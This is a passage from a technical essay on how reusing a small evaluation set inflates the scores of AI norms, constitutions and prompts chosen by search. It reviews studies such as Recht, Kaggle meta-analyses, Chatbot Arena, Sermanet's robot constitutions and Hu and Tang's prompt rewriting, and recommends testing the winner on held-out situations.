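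Years of tuning on the old pictures probably did not cause this drop, although the theory predicts that such tuning would lead to one. If it had, the latest models should have lost the most, since they had benefited from the most feedback, but they lost slightly less. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet set went with 1.1 extra points on the new one (1.7 on CIFAR-10). Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the pictures they had collected, the ImageNet models recovered almost exactly their old scores.

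Because the new pictures were harder, this experiment can't measure a small effect of reuse. Kaggle's competition data are better for that. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, which entrants get scores on throughout the competition, and a private part, which it uses once at the end, so neither part should be harder than the other. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little sign of overfitting, even in competitions with tens of thousands of submissions. The top submissions sometimes had a visible gap between the two scores, but it was typically below 1 point.

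The exceptions matter more for norms. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps between the public and private scores. Two had flawed splits, where the public and private parts differed systematically. The other three had very small tests. One, on the sentiment of reviews, had 3,528 submissions and a public part of 400 examples. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these three as clear cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the best entries and partly because small tests give noisy scores anyway. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, which is 25 times the size of the evaluation set in the running example.

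Mania and colleagues suggest that the large tests held up so well because the models were similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been 62%. When models make similar mistakes, trying another one gives a developer less of a new chance at a lucky score. Test size also matters. With 50,000 pictures and no allowance for similarity, the bound for fixed candidates allows 257,397 models of typical accuracy to all have scores within 1 percentage point of their true accuracy, with 95% probability. Taking similarity into account raised that number about fourfold.

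Blum and Hardt have a different explanation, based on how people use scores. A researcher who reacts only when a new model clearly beats the previous best learns very little from the other scores. Their remedy, the Ladder, enforces this by releasing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

### Contamination and harder tests

A score can also be lower on new situations because the model saw the old ones in training. This contamination can happen even if the developer scores only one norm, and only once.

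Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, compared models' scores on GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems, with their scores on 1,205 similar problems that they paid people to write and kept private. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to have larger drops, although this explained only about a third of the variation ($r^2=0.36$). The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think this is more likely because these models could solve new problems regardless of what they had memorized than because their developers had been more careful about training data.

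They also checked that the new problems weren't harder. People given 15 minutes solved 4.4 of the new ones on average and 4.1 of the old. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, did about equally well on both sets. The same reasoning works for norms:

| Why the score falls on new situations | Which scores fall | What should stay level |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and adaptive reuse | Those of norms chosen or revised because of their scores | The score of a norm written beforehand and never revised |
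| Contamination | Those of every norm, with a model that trained on the old situations | Scores with a model that never saw them |
| Harder situations | Those of every norm, with every model | Nothing, and people should find the new situations harder too |

Contamination usually raises all the candidates' scores together, so it affects the choice of norm less than the score the developer reports. But it can change the choice if one norm includes a worked example copied from the evaluation set, because the AI then has the answer to that situation in its prompt only when it is tested with that norm.

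### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, the most closely watched ranking of chatbots, rates models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and then publish the rating of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Many of the paper's contributors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

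To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. The ratings had margins of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, each rating has a standard deviation of about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 21 points too high by luck alone. The paper's own estimate of the gain is less reliable, because it puts the simulated effect of ten versions at about 100 points in one place and the effect of 20 versions at about 50 in another.

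LMArena, the site's operator, objected to the larger figure. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* states that the numbers in the original plot were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder, a news site, LMArena also disputed that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage, and stressed that only the released model enters the ranking. The software developer Simon Willison replied on his blog that this misses the point, because a company can use the private ratings to choose which model to release.

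Willison is right about the selection, but how much it inflates the published rating depends on which votes are counted. If the rating includes votes from the private test, it still reflects the luck that got the model chosen. A rating based only on votes cast after the company has chosen would exclude that luck, and the company would still benefit from having picked a somewhat better model.

Picking the best of 27 finished models is the fixed case. It becomes adaptive when the company uses the votes to make the next version. Singh and colleagues tested a strong form of this by training models on different mixtures of data and measuring how often each beat a reference model on ArenaHard, a test made from requests similar to Arena's. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought limited benefit on other tasks. The models had learned what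 this particular test rewards. A norm can also be fitted to a test, for instance by telling the AI to write in a style that the graders happen to like.

### Experiments from 2026

Two recent papers come to nearly opposite conclusions about reuse, mostly because they study different kinds of search. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to study what happens when researchers choose a model's training settings by its test score, which breaks a textbook rule. For each of 40 combinations of model type and task, they ran 30 searches. Each search tried 30 random settings and picked one winner by test score and another by score on a separate validation set. They then compared the two winners on the test set.

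On CIFAR-10, choosing by test score gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points. In almost half the searches, both methods gave the same settings, so there was no gain. On MRPC, a language task with about 4,000 examples to divide between training, validation and testing, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points, and the two methods seldom gave the same settings. Switching between methods hardly changed the ranking of model types on any task and never changed which type came first.

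This is good evidence that a modest search on a large test does little harm. But the settings were random, and no score influenced the choice of the next setting, so the result isn't evidence about adaptive reuse. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a search that uses earlier results to choose later settings could produce larger gaps.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied a search that learns, under conditions that favored it. They took the stored results of language models on four benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks, and split the items into a part for repeated use and a held-out part. Then they chose two models and created thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigns each prompt to one of the two. Finally, they took a majority vote of the routers that had scored well, much as Blum and Hardt did.

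The attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. In some trials, the attacker saw a router's overall score, but only if it set a new record. In the others, the attacker saw the router's score on each task, unless an earlier router had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The final router came first on the reused items in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% of trials with task scores, but it never came first on the held-out items.

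Releasing task scores does more harm than releasing overall scores, because a router can be the best in many ways on a benchmark with several tasks. A router that sets no overall record can still be the best yet for someone who cares mostly about coding, so its scores are released. This weakens Blum and Hardt's explanation of why reuse is usually harmless. When Allouah and Duchi released results on one benchmark only for improvements of more than half a point, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% with overall scores but was still 66.8% with task scores.

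They also proved that the difference holds in general. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, if the organizer limits the feedback in the best possible way. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. These are worst cases, and the routers are an attack no honest developer would carry out. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

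### Does the good record apply to norms?

Thousands of researchers used the same pictures for years, and Kaggle entrants sent in tens of thousands of submissions, yet the rankings held up. One could conclude that the worst-case theory assumes an adversary who doesn't exist, and that a developer who revises norms in good faith can reuse an evaluation set with little risk.

But the tests that stayed reliable under repeated use were mostly large. On ImageNet's 50,000 pictures, a majority vote of 100 lists of random yes/no answers would gain only 1.4 points, compared with more than 15 on 400 items. The problems on Kaggle were in small tests, where it was hard to tell overfitting from noise.

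The models also differed a lot in quality. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 26 points higher than AlexNet on ImageNet accuracy, while chance moves a score on that test by about 0.2 points. With differences that large, someone who follows the scores will mostly be following real improvements. In the running example, the spread is no larger than the measurement error, so a developer who follows the scores will be responding to chance about half the time.

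When one model is given different norms in its prompt, its answers may well agree as often as those of the ImageNet models did, which would limit the damage from reusing the evaluation set. There is less of this protection if the search deliberately tries very different constitutions. The protection from ignoring small improvements is also lost if a program rewrites the norm and acts on every difference in score, or if a developer goes through the results topic by topic.

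So the reassuring reading is probably right for a developer with 10,000 or more situations who makes a few dozen revisions and looks only at overall scores. Nothing in the record justifies it for a developer with 400 situations and an automatic search. That developer should count every norm that anyone has scored on the set, including abandoned drafts and norms from earlier projects, and treat the formula's result for that number as a minimum. The developer should also note separately any scores broken down by topic, because they allow the rule-by-rule merging that produced a million constitutions from two.

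If the standard is a set of human labels, the developer can also measure how much a search procedure can inflate a score. To do this, the developer shuffles the labels at random among the situations and reruns the whole search, including the rewriting. No norm can really predict shuffled labels. If 60% of them are "yes", a norm that always answers "yes" gets 60%, and anything the search achieves above that is inflation. The search with real labels will probably produce less inflation, because some of its revisions will be real improvements. But a procedure that reaches 75% on shuffled labels could have produced much of its score on the real labels in the same way.

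## Checking real searches for norms and instructions

Most accounts of a search give the winner's score but little information about how much of it was luck. Two recent searches for norms include enough figures to estimate this. A larger study, of models that rewrite their own instructions, measured it directly by scoring the results on hundreds of fresh items.

### 339 robot constitutions

In March 2025, Sermanet and colleagues ranked 339 constitutions by how often a model applying them agreed with human labels, averaged over two modes. In normal mode, the model read the constitution and judged whether an instruction to a robot violated it. In adversary mode, the prompt also told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad while still following the constitution strictly. A vague constitution does badly in adversary mode because the model has to rely on its own judgment.

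| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 rules from photographs, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| 128 rules from science fiction, amended ten times | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.6% |
| 128 rules from science fiction, amended five times | 86.4% | 79.1% | 82.8% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Nine rules from Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
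| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| "No Rules" | 64.8% | 37.7% | 51.2% |

The validation set has 310 scenes (photographs or short written situations), 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. If the labels are independent of one another, the standard error of the top score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.843\times 0.157}{1140}} = 0.011,$$

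or 1.1 points, and perhaps a little less because each score averages two runs.

The labels are probably not independent, since many concern the same scene. One part of the set has 789 labels for 50 scenes, about 16 each. Another part has no labels, and a third has 35 labels for 100 scenes, so the labels cover at most 186 scenes. If a constitution that fails on one instruction in a scene tends to fail on the others too, the data are closer to 186 independent results than to 1,140. The standard error could then be as large as 2.7 points.

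Two constitutions tested on the same labels also share some of their chance error. If they share half, as Wang found for pairs of models, the difference between their scores has about the same standard error as a single score. The top four are within 2 points of one another, so the data can't rank them. The winner's 9-point lead over Asimov's laws is more than three standard errors even on the pessimistic assumption. Its 33-point lead over "No Rules", which does no better than a coin toss, is beyond doubt. Its 6-point lead over Anthropic's nine rules is nearly six standard errors on the optimistic assumption but only 2.3 on the pessimistic one.

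These comparisons treat the winner as if someone had picked it in advance. To allow for the search, we can use the formula for the overstatement. The published ranking lists 37 of the 339 constitutions. Leaving out two that give the model no guidance, the averages have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. With $\kappa = 2.90$ for 339 candidates and half the error variance shared, the overstatement is

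$$2.90\times\frac{1.1^2/2}{4.5}\approx 0.4 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 2.90\times\frac{2.7^2/2}{4.5}\approx 2.3$$

points, depending on how independent the labels are. Even this may be too low. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of 339 would be about 90%. The actual scores crowd together well below that, and luck decides more among candidates that are nearly equal. An overstatement of 2.3 points would leave the winner's lead over Anthropic's nine rules in some doubt.

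A pattern across several constitutions is better evidence than a single top score. The two highest-scoring constitutions were made by the same method, 128 rules and ten rounds of amendments, from different sources of rules. The version from photographs scored 74.5% before amendments, 80.5% after five rounds and 84.3% after ten. This is good evidence that the method works, at least for long constitutions, but weaker evidence that this version is better than its nearest rivals. Amending Asimov's laws in the same way lowered their score from 75.1% to 67.7%.

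Sermanet and colleagues suggest the constitution with 32 rules from science fiction as a better compromise, because it is 24 times shorter than the top-scoring constitution and scores only 2 points lower. It scored 82.3% after two rounds of amendments, but 78.1% after five and 80.1% after ten. Either the third to fifth rounds made it worse, or the 82.3% was partly luck. A developer who uses the two-round version should expect a score nearer 80%.

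Adaptive reuse probably added little here. The rules came only from training data, and the amendments came from cases that a language model invented, without using validation scores. The researchers did assemble a few constitutions by hand from the best performers, but the winner isn't one of them. The paper mentions a separate test split, but its main results come from validation data, so there is no score on fresh data to compare with the winner's 84.3%.

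Another test covered seven driving emergencies, such as a command to drive into a bus. Several constitutions and one version of the model with no constitution got all seven right. But a constitution that is right 80% of the time would get all seven right about once in five tries, so the test can't distinguish a good constitution from a very good one. Its published results don't include the winner of the main ranking.

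### A different winner in normal mode

The winner depends on what the score counts. In normal mode alone, the best constitution in the published ranking is "Good Person", amended once, at 88.8%. The overall winner, which has nearly 300,000 characters, comes fifth at 87.7%. A constitution that reads only "Do no harm" gets 86.3%. With a standard error of at least 1 point, the 1.4-point gap between those two could easily be chance.

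Nearly all of the winner's advantage therefore comes from adversary mode, where it beats "Good Person" by almost 20 points. Weighting the two modes equally is a value judgment, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Among the listed constitutions, the winner stays first if adversary mode gets between about 7% and 79% of the weight. A shorter constitution wins below that range, and the science-fiction version with ten rounds of amendments wins above it. A developer who expects almost no attacks on the robot's model could reasonably choose a short constitution, which would also be much cheaper to run and easier for people to check.

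On the part of the benchmark based on hospital injury reports, yet another constitution came first. It has only six rules and scored 94.7% agreement. It also came first with a second model, GPT4-Turbo, at 93.2%. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one model explains the result, but both models were tested against the same 163 labels, so any luck in the choice of cases would have helped the constitution both times. A constitution's effect can also depend on the model. Asimov's laws scored 87.6% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 2 points below that model without a constitution, and 92.0% with GPT4-Turbo, slightly above that model without one.

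### Six agents and two runs per candidate

Kumar and colleagues retested their winning constitution after the search, which allows a direct estimate of how much its search score was overstated. The simulation always removes four of the six agents, so survival can contribute at most 0.1 to a run's score, and the highest possible score is 0.6. The evolved constitution and the helpful-harmless-honest one both get the full 0.1 for survival and lose nothing for aggression. Their scores differ only because of the projects, which reached 91% of their target under the evolved constitution and 30% under the other.

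Over 30 iterations, the search tested about 90 rewritten constitutions in two simulations each. The best score rose to 0.254 by iteration 11, to 0.517 by iteration 18 and to 0.577 at iteration 23, when a rewrite put depositing resources first.

Kumar and colleagues then ran this constitution eight more times. They report an average of 0.556 over ten runs, a figure that includes the two runs from the search. Taking those two out gives the average of the fresh runs:

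$$\frac{10\times 0.556 - 2\times 0.577}{8} = 0.551.$$

The search score was therefore about 0.026 too high. Keeping the two lucky runs in the final average makes this error look a fifth smaller.

The published figures are not quite consistent, though. The paper gives the range of the ten runs as 0.550 to 0.570, but two runs can't average 0.577 if neither exceeds 0.570. The standard deviation of 0.008 is also too small, because with two runs averaging 0.577 and eight averaging 0.551, it would have to be at least 0.010. Perhaps all ten runs were new, in which case the overstatement would be $0.577 - 0.556 = 0.021$. Either way, the overstatement is between 0.02 and 0.03.

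The overstatement is much smaller than the winner's lead. The winner's fresh average of 0.551 is 0.302 above the score of the helpful-harmless-honest constitution and 0.219 above that of the one Claude 4.5 Opus wrote, or about twelve and eight times the overstatement. Two runs per candidate were enough to find an improvement this large, but they would not be enough to choose between two constitutions that differ by 0.02.

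The winning constitution's score was inflated only slightly, partly because its scores were consistent between runs. Scores for the helpful-harmless-honest constitution had a standard deviation of 0.05, so an average of two runs has a standard error of about 0.035. If all 90 candidates had been equally good and their scores had varied that much, the highest average would have been about 0.087 too high.

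The eight extra runs correct for luck within one search, but Kumar and colleagues also selected among searches. They ran five and presented the top-scoring constitution from the best one. The three searches with a single population reached best scores of 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and the two with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530. Although 0.551 is a fair estimate for this particular constitution, a developer who repeated the procedure once should expect a lower score.

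The extra runs may also have all used the same map, since the settings give a single random seed for the grid. If so, the resources were in the same places each time, and the ten runs measured only the randomness in the agents' behaviour. The constitution could then suit that map better than others. "Deposit needed resources immediately" is general enough to work on most maps, so this probably accounts for little of the lead, but a few runs on new maps would test that.

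### Two runs or five?

A follow-up from May 2026 suggests that two runs can be too few when the search has to retain what it finds. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) put two teams of three agents on a larger grid. One team kept the winning constitution from the first study. A search rewrote the other team's constitution solely to lower the first team's score, $S_B$. The target was $1-S_B$, so a higher number means more damage.

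| Runs per candidate | Rounds of search | Highest result | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.871 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.917 | 0.516 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.873 | 0.825 |

With two runs per candidate, the search found a damaging constitution but later replaced it with a weaker one. This can happen when a weaker rewrite gets a lucky score, and the next rewrites then start from the weaker text. The average number of rules in that search rose from fewer than six to almost nine, as the model added productive rules that didn't count toward the target. With five runs per candidate, the search kept a strongly damaging constitution to the end.

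Kumar and colleagues blame both the noise in the scores and the rewriting model's tendencies. Going from two runs to five reduces the error from randomness by only 37%, so noise is probably not the only cause. Each row of the table also comes from a single search. The two searches with two runs per candidate followed quite different paths, one peaking in round 5 and the other in round 23, so some of the advantage of five runs could be luck. In another game with fewer possible actions, a search with two runs per candidate held steady at about 0.80. Five runs per candidate is a sensible default for this kind of search, but the evidence for that number is weak.

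In that other game, the language model also sometimes wrote constitutions with programming errors that prevented them from loading, and both teams then scored zero. Under a target of $1-S_B$, a zero for the opponent would count as a perfect result. The search produced nothing usable for nine rounds. A developer should read the winning norm, and some of the conversations or runs behind its score, before looking at statistics.

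### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In October 2026, Hu and Tang published a much more thorough study of how a search inflates its own results. They used three tasks. In TREC, a model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they need. In Banking77, it sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 types. In GSM8K, it solves school maths problems. Every item has one right answer, so nobody has to judge whether a response was kind or safe. But the procedure is the same as when a developer revises a norm, scores it on past situations and keeps the revision if it scores higher.

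The model starts with a short, one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, it is given the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The program scores these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stays the same in every round, and adopts the best version if it scores higher than the current one. Hu and Tang then compare the selection-set scores with results on 600 held-out items.

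They wrote down their design and hypotheses before the first of 336 runs. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool of items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. This table gives the results for the plain rule of adopting whatever scores better, in percentage points, averaged over eight repetitions:

| Task and model | Real gain, 16 items | Final score too high by | Real gain, 256 items | Final score too high by |
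|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion parameters | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion parameters | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the scores on 16 items rose by 12.5 points during the search while the instructions became slightly worse. A developer who saw only the selection scores could not have distinguished this case from TREC, where much of the improvement was real.

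Using more items to select instructions led to better ones on TREC, but not clearly on GSM8K, where no version of the procedure gained more than 3.1 points. A larger selection set can't help much if the model rarely writes a better instruction, though it does let the developer see that there has been little progress.

In exploratory runs with three repetitions, the instructions for Banking77 became 5.4 points worse with 16 items. The planned runs corrected this to a loss of 0.6 points, well within chance. The scores were inflated in both sets of runs.

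#### Most later rewrites are harmful

Hu and Tang scored every candidate in some runs on held-out items to see how often a rewrite helps. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often improved it, and on TREC at least three-quarters of first rewrites did. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write them made little difference.

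With a small selection set, it is hard to tell the few good rewrites from the many bad ones. A model answers many items differently under two versions of an instruction, so with 16 items the difference between their scores has a standard error of roughly 4 to 11 points. The highest-scoring of the four rewrites in a round always scored above the average of the four, but only 1% to 51% of that lead was real, depending on the task and model.

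In the first round, before any reuse, the formula predicted the inflation well on average. When the program adopted a rewrite in that round, the gain on 16 items was too high by 9.1 points on average, and the formula predicted 9.0. With 64 items, the gain was too high by 3.2 points, and the prediction was 3.8. The formula was less accurate for some individual tasks. On Banking77 with 16 items, the gain was too high by 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0, though that comparison included only four adoptions.

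The current instruction's score became more inflated as the search went on. With 16 items, it was 7.6 points too high during the first three rounds and 13.6 points too high in the second half. With 256 items, the excess rose from zero to 1.7 points.

### How an inflated score blocks later changes

Each later adoption added less inflation than the formula would predict for a fresh selection set. With 16 items, the measured gain over an instruction that had itself been selected on those items was too high by 5.2 points on average, rather than the expected 9.7. Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call lock-in. A new version has to beat the current instruction's score, including the part due to luck, and that threshold is too high for a version that doesn't inherit the luck.

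Suppose the current instruction is right half the time but got 11 of the 16 selection items right. A rewrite that is right 60% of the time would be a large improvement, but it needs 12 correct answers to replace the current instruction. If the two instructions' results are independent, the chance of this is only 17%. If the current instruction had got 8 items right, as expected from its accuracy, the chance would be 72%.

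The same barrier also keeps out bad rewrites. A rewrite that is right only 40% of the time would have a 14% chance of replacing an instruction that scored 8, and a 0.5% chance of replacing one that scored 11. When most rewrites are harmful, keeping them out may matter more than the missed improvements.

The data fit this account but don't prove it. Late in the search, 14% of rewrites beat the current instruction by less than 1.8 points on the held-out items, and the program adopted almost none of them. Those gains are so small that many may not be real. Only 2.3% of late rewrites beat it by more than 1.8 points, so there were few large improvements to miss.

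Hu and Tang tested on TREC, with 64 items, whether drawing new selection items in every round helps, as it should if lock-in is mostly harmful. With new items, the program adopted twice as many rewrites as with fixed items, and a larger share of them were harmful. The final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for fixed items. The size of the difference is uncertain, because this was a small exploratory test with three repetitions and the runs with new items also produced fewer usable rewrites. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that new situations in every round will lead to a better norm, even though they measure each change more fairly.

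### Stricter rules for accepting a change

One response to inflated scores is to demand stronger evidence before adopting a change. Hu and Tang tested three ways to do so. A significance test requires the best rewrite to beat the current instruction at the 5% level. A confirmation rule requires the rewrite that does best on half of the selection items to also win on the other half. A Bayesian rule requires a rewrite's expected true gain to be positive, given a pilot study of how good rewrites usually are.

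Stricter rules worked in single decisions with fresh selection items. With 16 items, adopting whichever version scored higher lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better than that, mostly because it adopted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the rewrites it adopted were still harmful.

Over whole searches, this advantage disappeared. These are the real gains with 16 selection items, in percentage points:

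| Rule | TREC, small model | TREC, larger model | Banking77 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt whatever scores better | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Confirm on the other half | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bayesian rule | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |
| Significance test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On average, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below the simplest rule, and the confirmation rule ended 1.6 points below it. Both differences could be due to chance, so although these rules didn't help, they may not have done harm. The significance test was clearly too strict for TREC, where it adopted only three rewrites in 16 searches and missed most of the available improvement. On Banking77 it adopted nothing, which was a good result because almost no rewrites were worth adopting.

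Lock-in is one likely reason for the difference between single decisions and whole searches. The current instruction's inflated score already makes the simplest rule stricter than it looks, so adding a further requirement helps less. The confirmation rule also compares the rewrites on half as many items, and the Bayesian rule relies on a pilot that can be wrong. On GSM8K, where the Bayesian rule did worst, the pilot was a single run.

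Using more selection items helped more than any of these rules. With the simplest rule, the average real gain across the four columns rose from 7.2 points with 16 items to 9.3 with 64 and 11.8 with 256. Going from 16 to 256 items takes 16 times as many evaluations, but that is often practical for a developer choosing a norm to use for months.

These results don't support replacing a norm that people rely on just because a new one scored slightly better. The experiment measured average accuracy after 20 rounds and did not account for the drawbacks of changing norms. If every change confuses users or requires a new safety review, a developer has a good reason to use a stricter rule for accepting changes than the one that performed best here.

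### Starting from a good instruction

A developer revising an established norm starts with more than a single vague sentence, so Hu and Tang ran a search with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an already competent instruction. Over eight repetitions with 16 items, the selection scores rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 items, the selection scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

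They added four of the eight repetitions after seeing the first four, so the exact figures are less reliable, but the overstatement was large in both batches. This experiment is probably their closest to the choice of a norm, because there is little room for improvement and almost all of the apparent progress can be luck.

The same thing happened with two widely available programs that search for better prompts. One of them, GEPA, has a language model reflect on failures and rewrite the instruction, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set it uses throughout the search. With 16 validation items and a one-sentence initial instruction, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, of which 19.2 were real, and 18.8 on Banking77, of which 1.2 were real. When it started from one of its own best results, it reported a gain of 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6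 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

With more validation items, GEPA reported its gains far more accurately, but the real gains did not clearly improve. A small set allows a much wider search for the same number of evaluations. After 2,250 evaluations on TREC, GEPA had collected 91 candidates with 16 items and nine with 256. It reported gains of 45.0 points with 16 items and 17.0 with 256, but the real gains were nearly equal, at 18.5 and 19.0. This matches the earlier arithmetic for a fixed budget.

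MIPROv2, the other program, writes 16 instructions at the start and then searches among them. Because this set is fixed, using more validation items can't reduce the number of candidates, so it should improve the choice. It did on TREC, where the real gain was 11.4 points with 256 validation items and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77, the instructions chosen using 16 validation items were actually 1.6 points worse than the original, although their validation scores were 5 points higher.

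Very small sets also produce ties. In three of the ten MIPROv2 searches with 16 items, between six and nine instructions shared the top score, and the program kept the first of them, which was the original instruction. A score on 16 items can take only 17 values, so even a perfect statistical correction couldn't separate those instructions.

### An audit with 64 fresh items

The formula can correct for luck within a round, but not for the inflation that builds up when a search keeps using the same items. Hu and Tang applied such a correction to 151 searches with 16 selection items. It removed nearly all of the average bias, but it subtracted too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on the other two tasks.

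Fresh items solve this problem more directly. Hu and Tang simulated an audit at the end of each search, in which a developer scores the original and current instructions on items not used to choose between versions. An audit with 64 items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search. SIREN, a method for reporting results after this kind of search, also relies on held-out items.

| Estimate of the gain after a search with 16 selection items | Average bias | Typical error |
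|---|---|---|
| The search's own score | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same score with the correction | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 fresh items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 fresh items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 fresh items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise. For a 64-item audit it was 5.7 points, almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2. Such an audit would usually be enough to expose a claimed gain of 25 points that was really 2, but not to distinguish a gain of 2 points from a loss of 2. Hu and Tang estimate that making that distinction would take a few hundred items.

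A small audit is also less useful after a search that used many items. With 256 selection items, the search's own score had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-item audit. On average, the audit was still right and the search's score was still 1.8 points too high, but for a single decision the search's score was usually closer to the truth.

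## Testing the winner on fresh situations

A selection score is too high because the same situations both pick the winner and score it. Hu and Tang's 64-item audits avoided this by using items that had played no part in the choice. A developer can plan such a test before the search begins:

1. Draw a random sample of the past situations and lock it away as the held-out set. No person or program that writes candidates may see these situations or any scores on them.
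2. Run the whole search on the remaining situations.
3. Freeze the winner, including its exact wording, the version and settings of the AI model, and the scoring method.
4. Score the winner once on the held-out set and report the result with its margin of error, even if it is disappointing.

The developer can still run the AI several times on each situation and average the results, as long as they fix the number of runs in advance.

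Write $\tilde v_w$ for the winner's score on the held-out set. Since these situations had no influence on which candidate won, they are no more likely to suit the winner than any other situations of the same kind, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde v_w \mid w] = v_w .$$

The overstatement is therefore zero on average, no matter how many candidates the developer tried or how the search used earlier scores. The result still applies only to situations like the past ones, so it can't show how well the norm will do if people start using the system differently.

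A margin of error around the selection score can't replace a test on fresh situations. In the running example, the usual 95% interval around 87.1% runs from 83.8% to 90.4% and excludes the winner's expected true past value of 83.5%. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* simulates this mistake with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items. The usual interval around the top score contained the true value in only 49.3% of trials, and every interval that missed was too high.

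### How many situations to hold out

If the winner's true past value is 83.5%, its fresh score has a 95% margin (about twice the measurement error) of 7.3 points with 100 situations, 3.6 with 400, 1.8 with 1,600 and 0.9 with 6,400. The margin is wider if several situations come from the same conversation or user.

The test needs few runs of the AI. The search in the running example took 40,000 runs, and scoring one norm on 400 more situations takes 400. But situations may be scarce, and any that the developer holds out can't help to choose the winner. Suppose the developer has 800 past situations and 100 candidates with the same mean and spread as before, and with independent errors:

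| Used in the search | Held out | Winner's true past value | Margin of the fresh score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 | 82.9% | ±3.0 |
| 400 | 400 | 83.5% | ±3.6 |
| 600 | 200 | 83.9% | ±5.1 |
| 700 | 100 | 84.0% | ±7.2 |
| 800 | 0 | 84.1% | no fresh score |

Holding out half the situations lowers the quality of the chosen norm by about half a point, a small loss for a score that people can rely on. Holding out only 100 avoids most of that loss but leaves a margin of error of 7 points, which is too wide for most decisions. An even split is a reasonable default. A developer who only wants the best norm, and doesn't need to know how good it is, can use all the situations in the search.

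### Comparing the winner with the current norm

Usually the developer also wants to know whether the winner is better than the norm already in use. Running both on the same held-out situations makes this comparison more precise, because luck that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out in the difference between them.

Suppose the current norm's true past value is 80%, the winner's is 83.5%, and they disagree on 16% of situations. In a test of 400 situations, they would disagree on 64 on average, with the winner passing 39 of those and the current norm 25. The difference is 3.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. If the developer had tested each norm on its own set of 400, the margin of error would have been 5.3 points, and reducing it to 3.9 would take about 750 situations for each norm.

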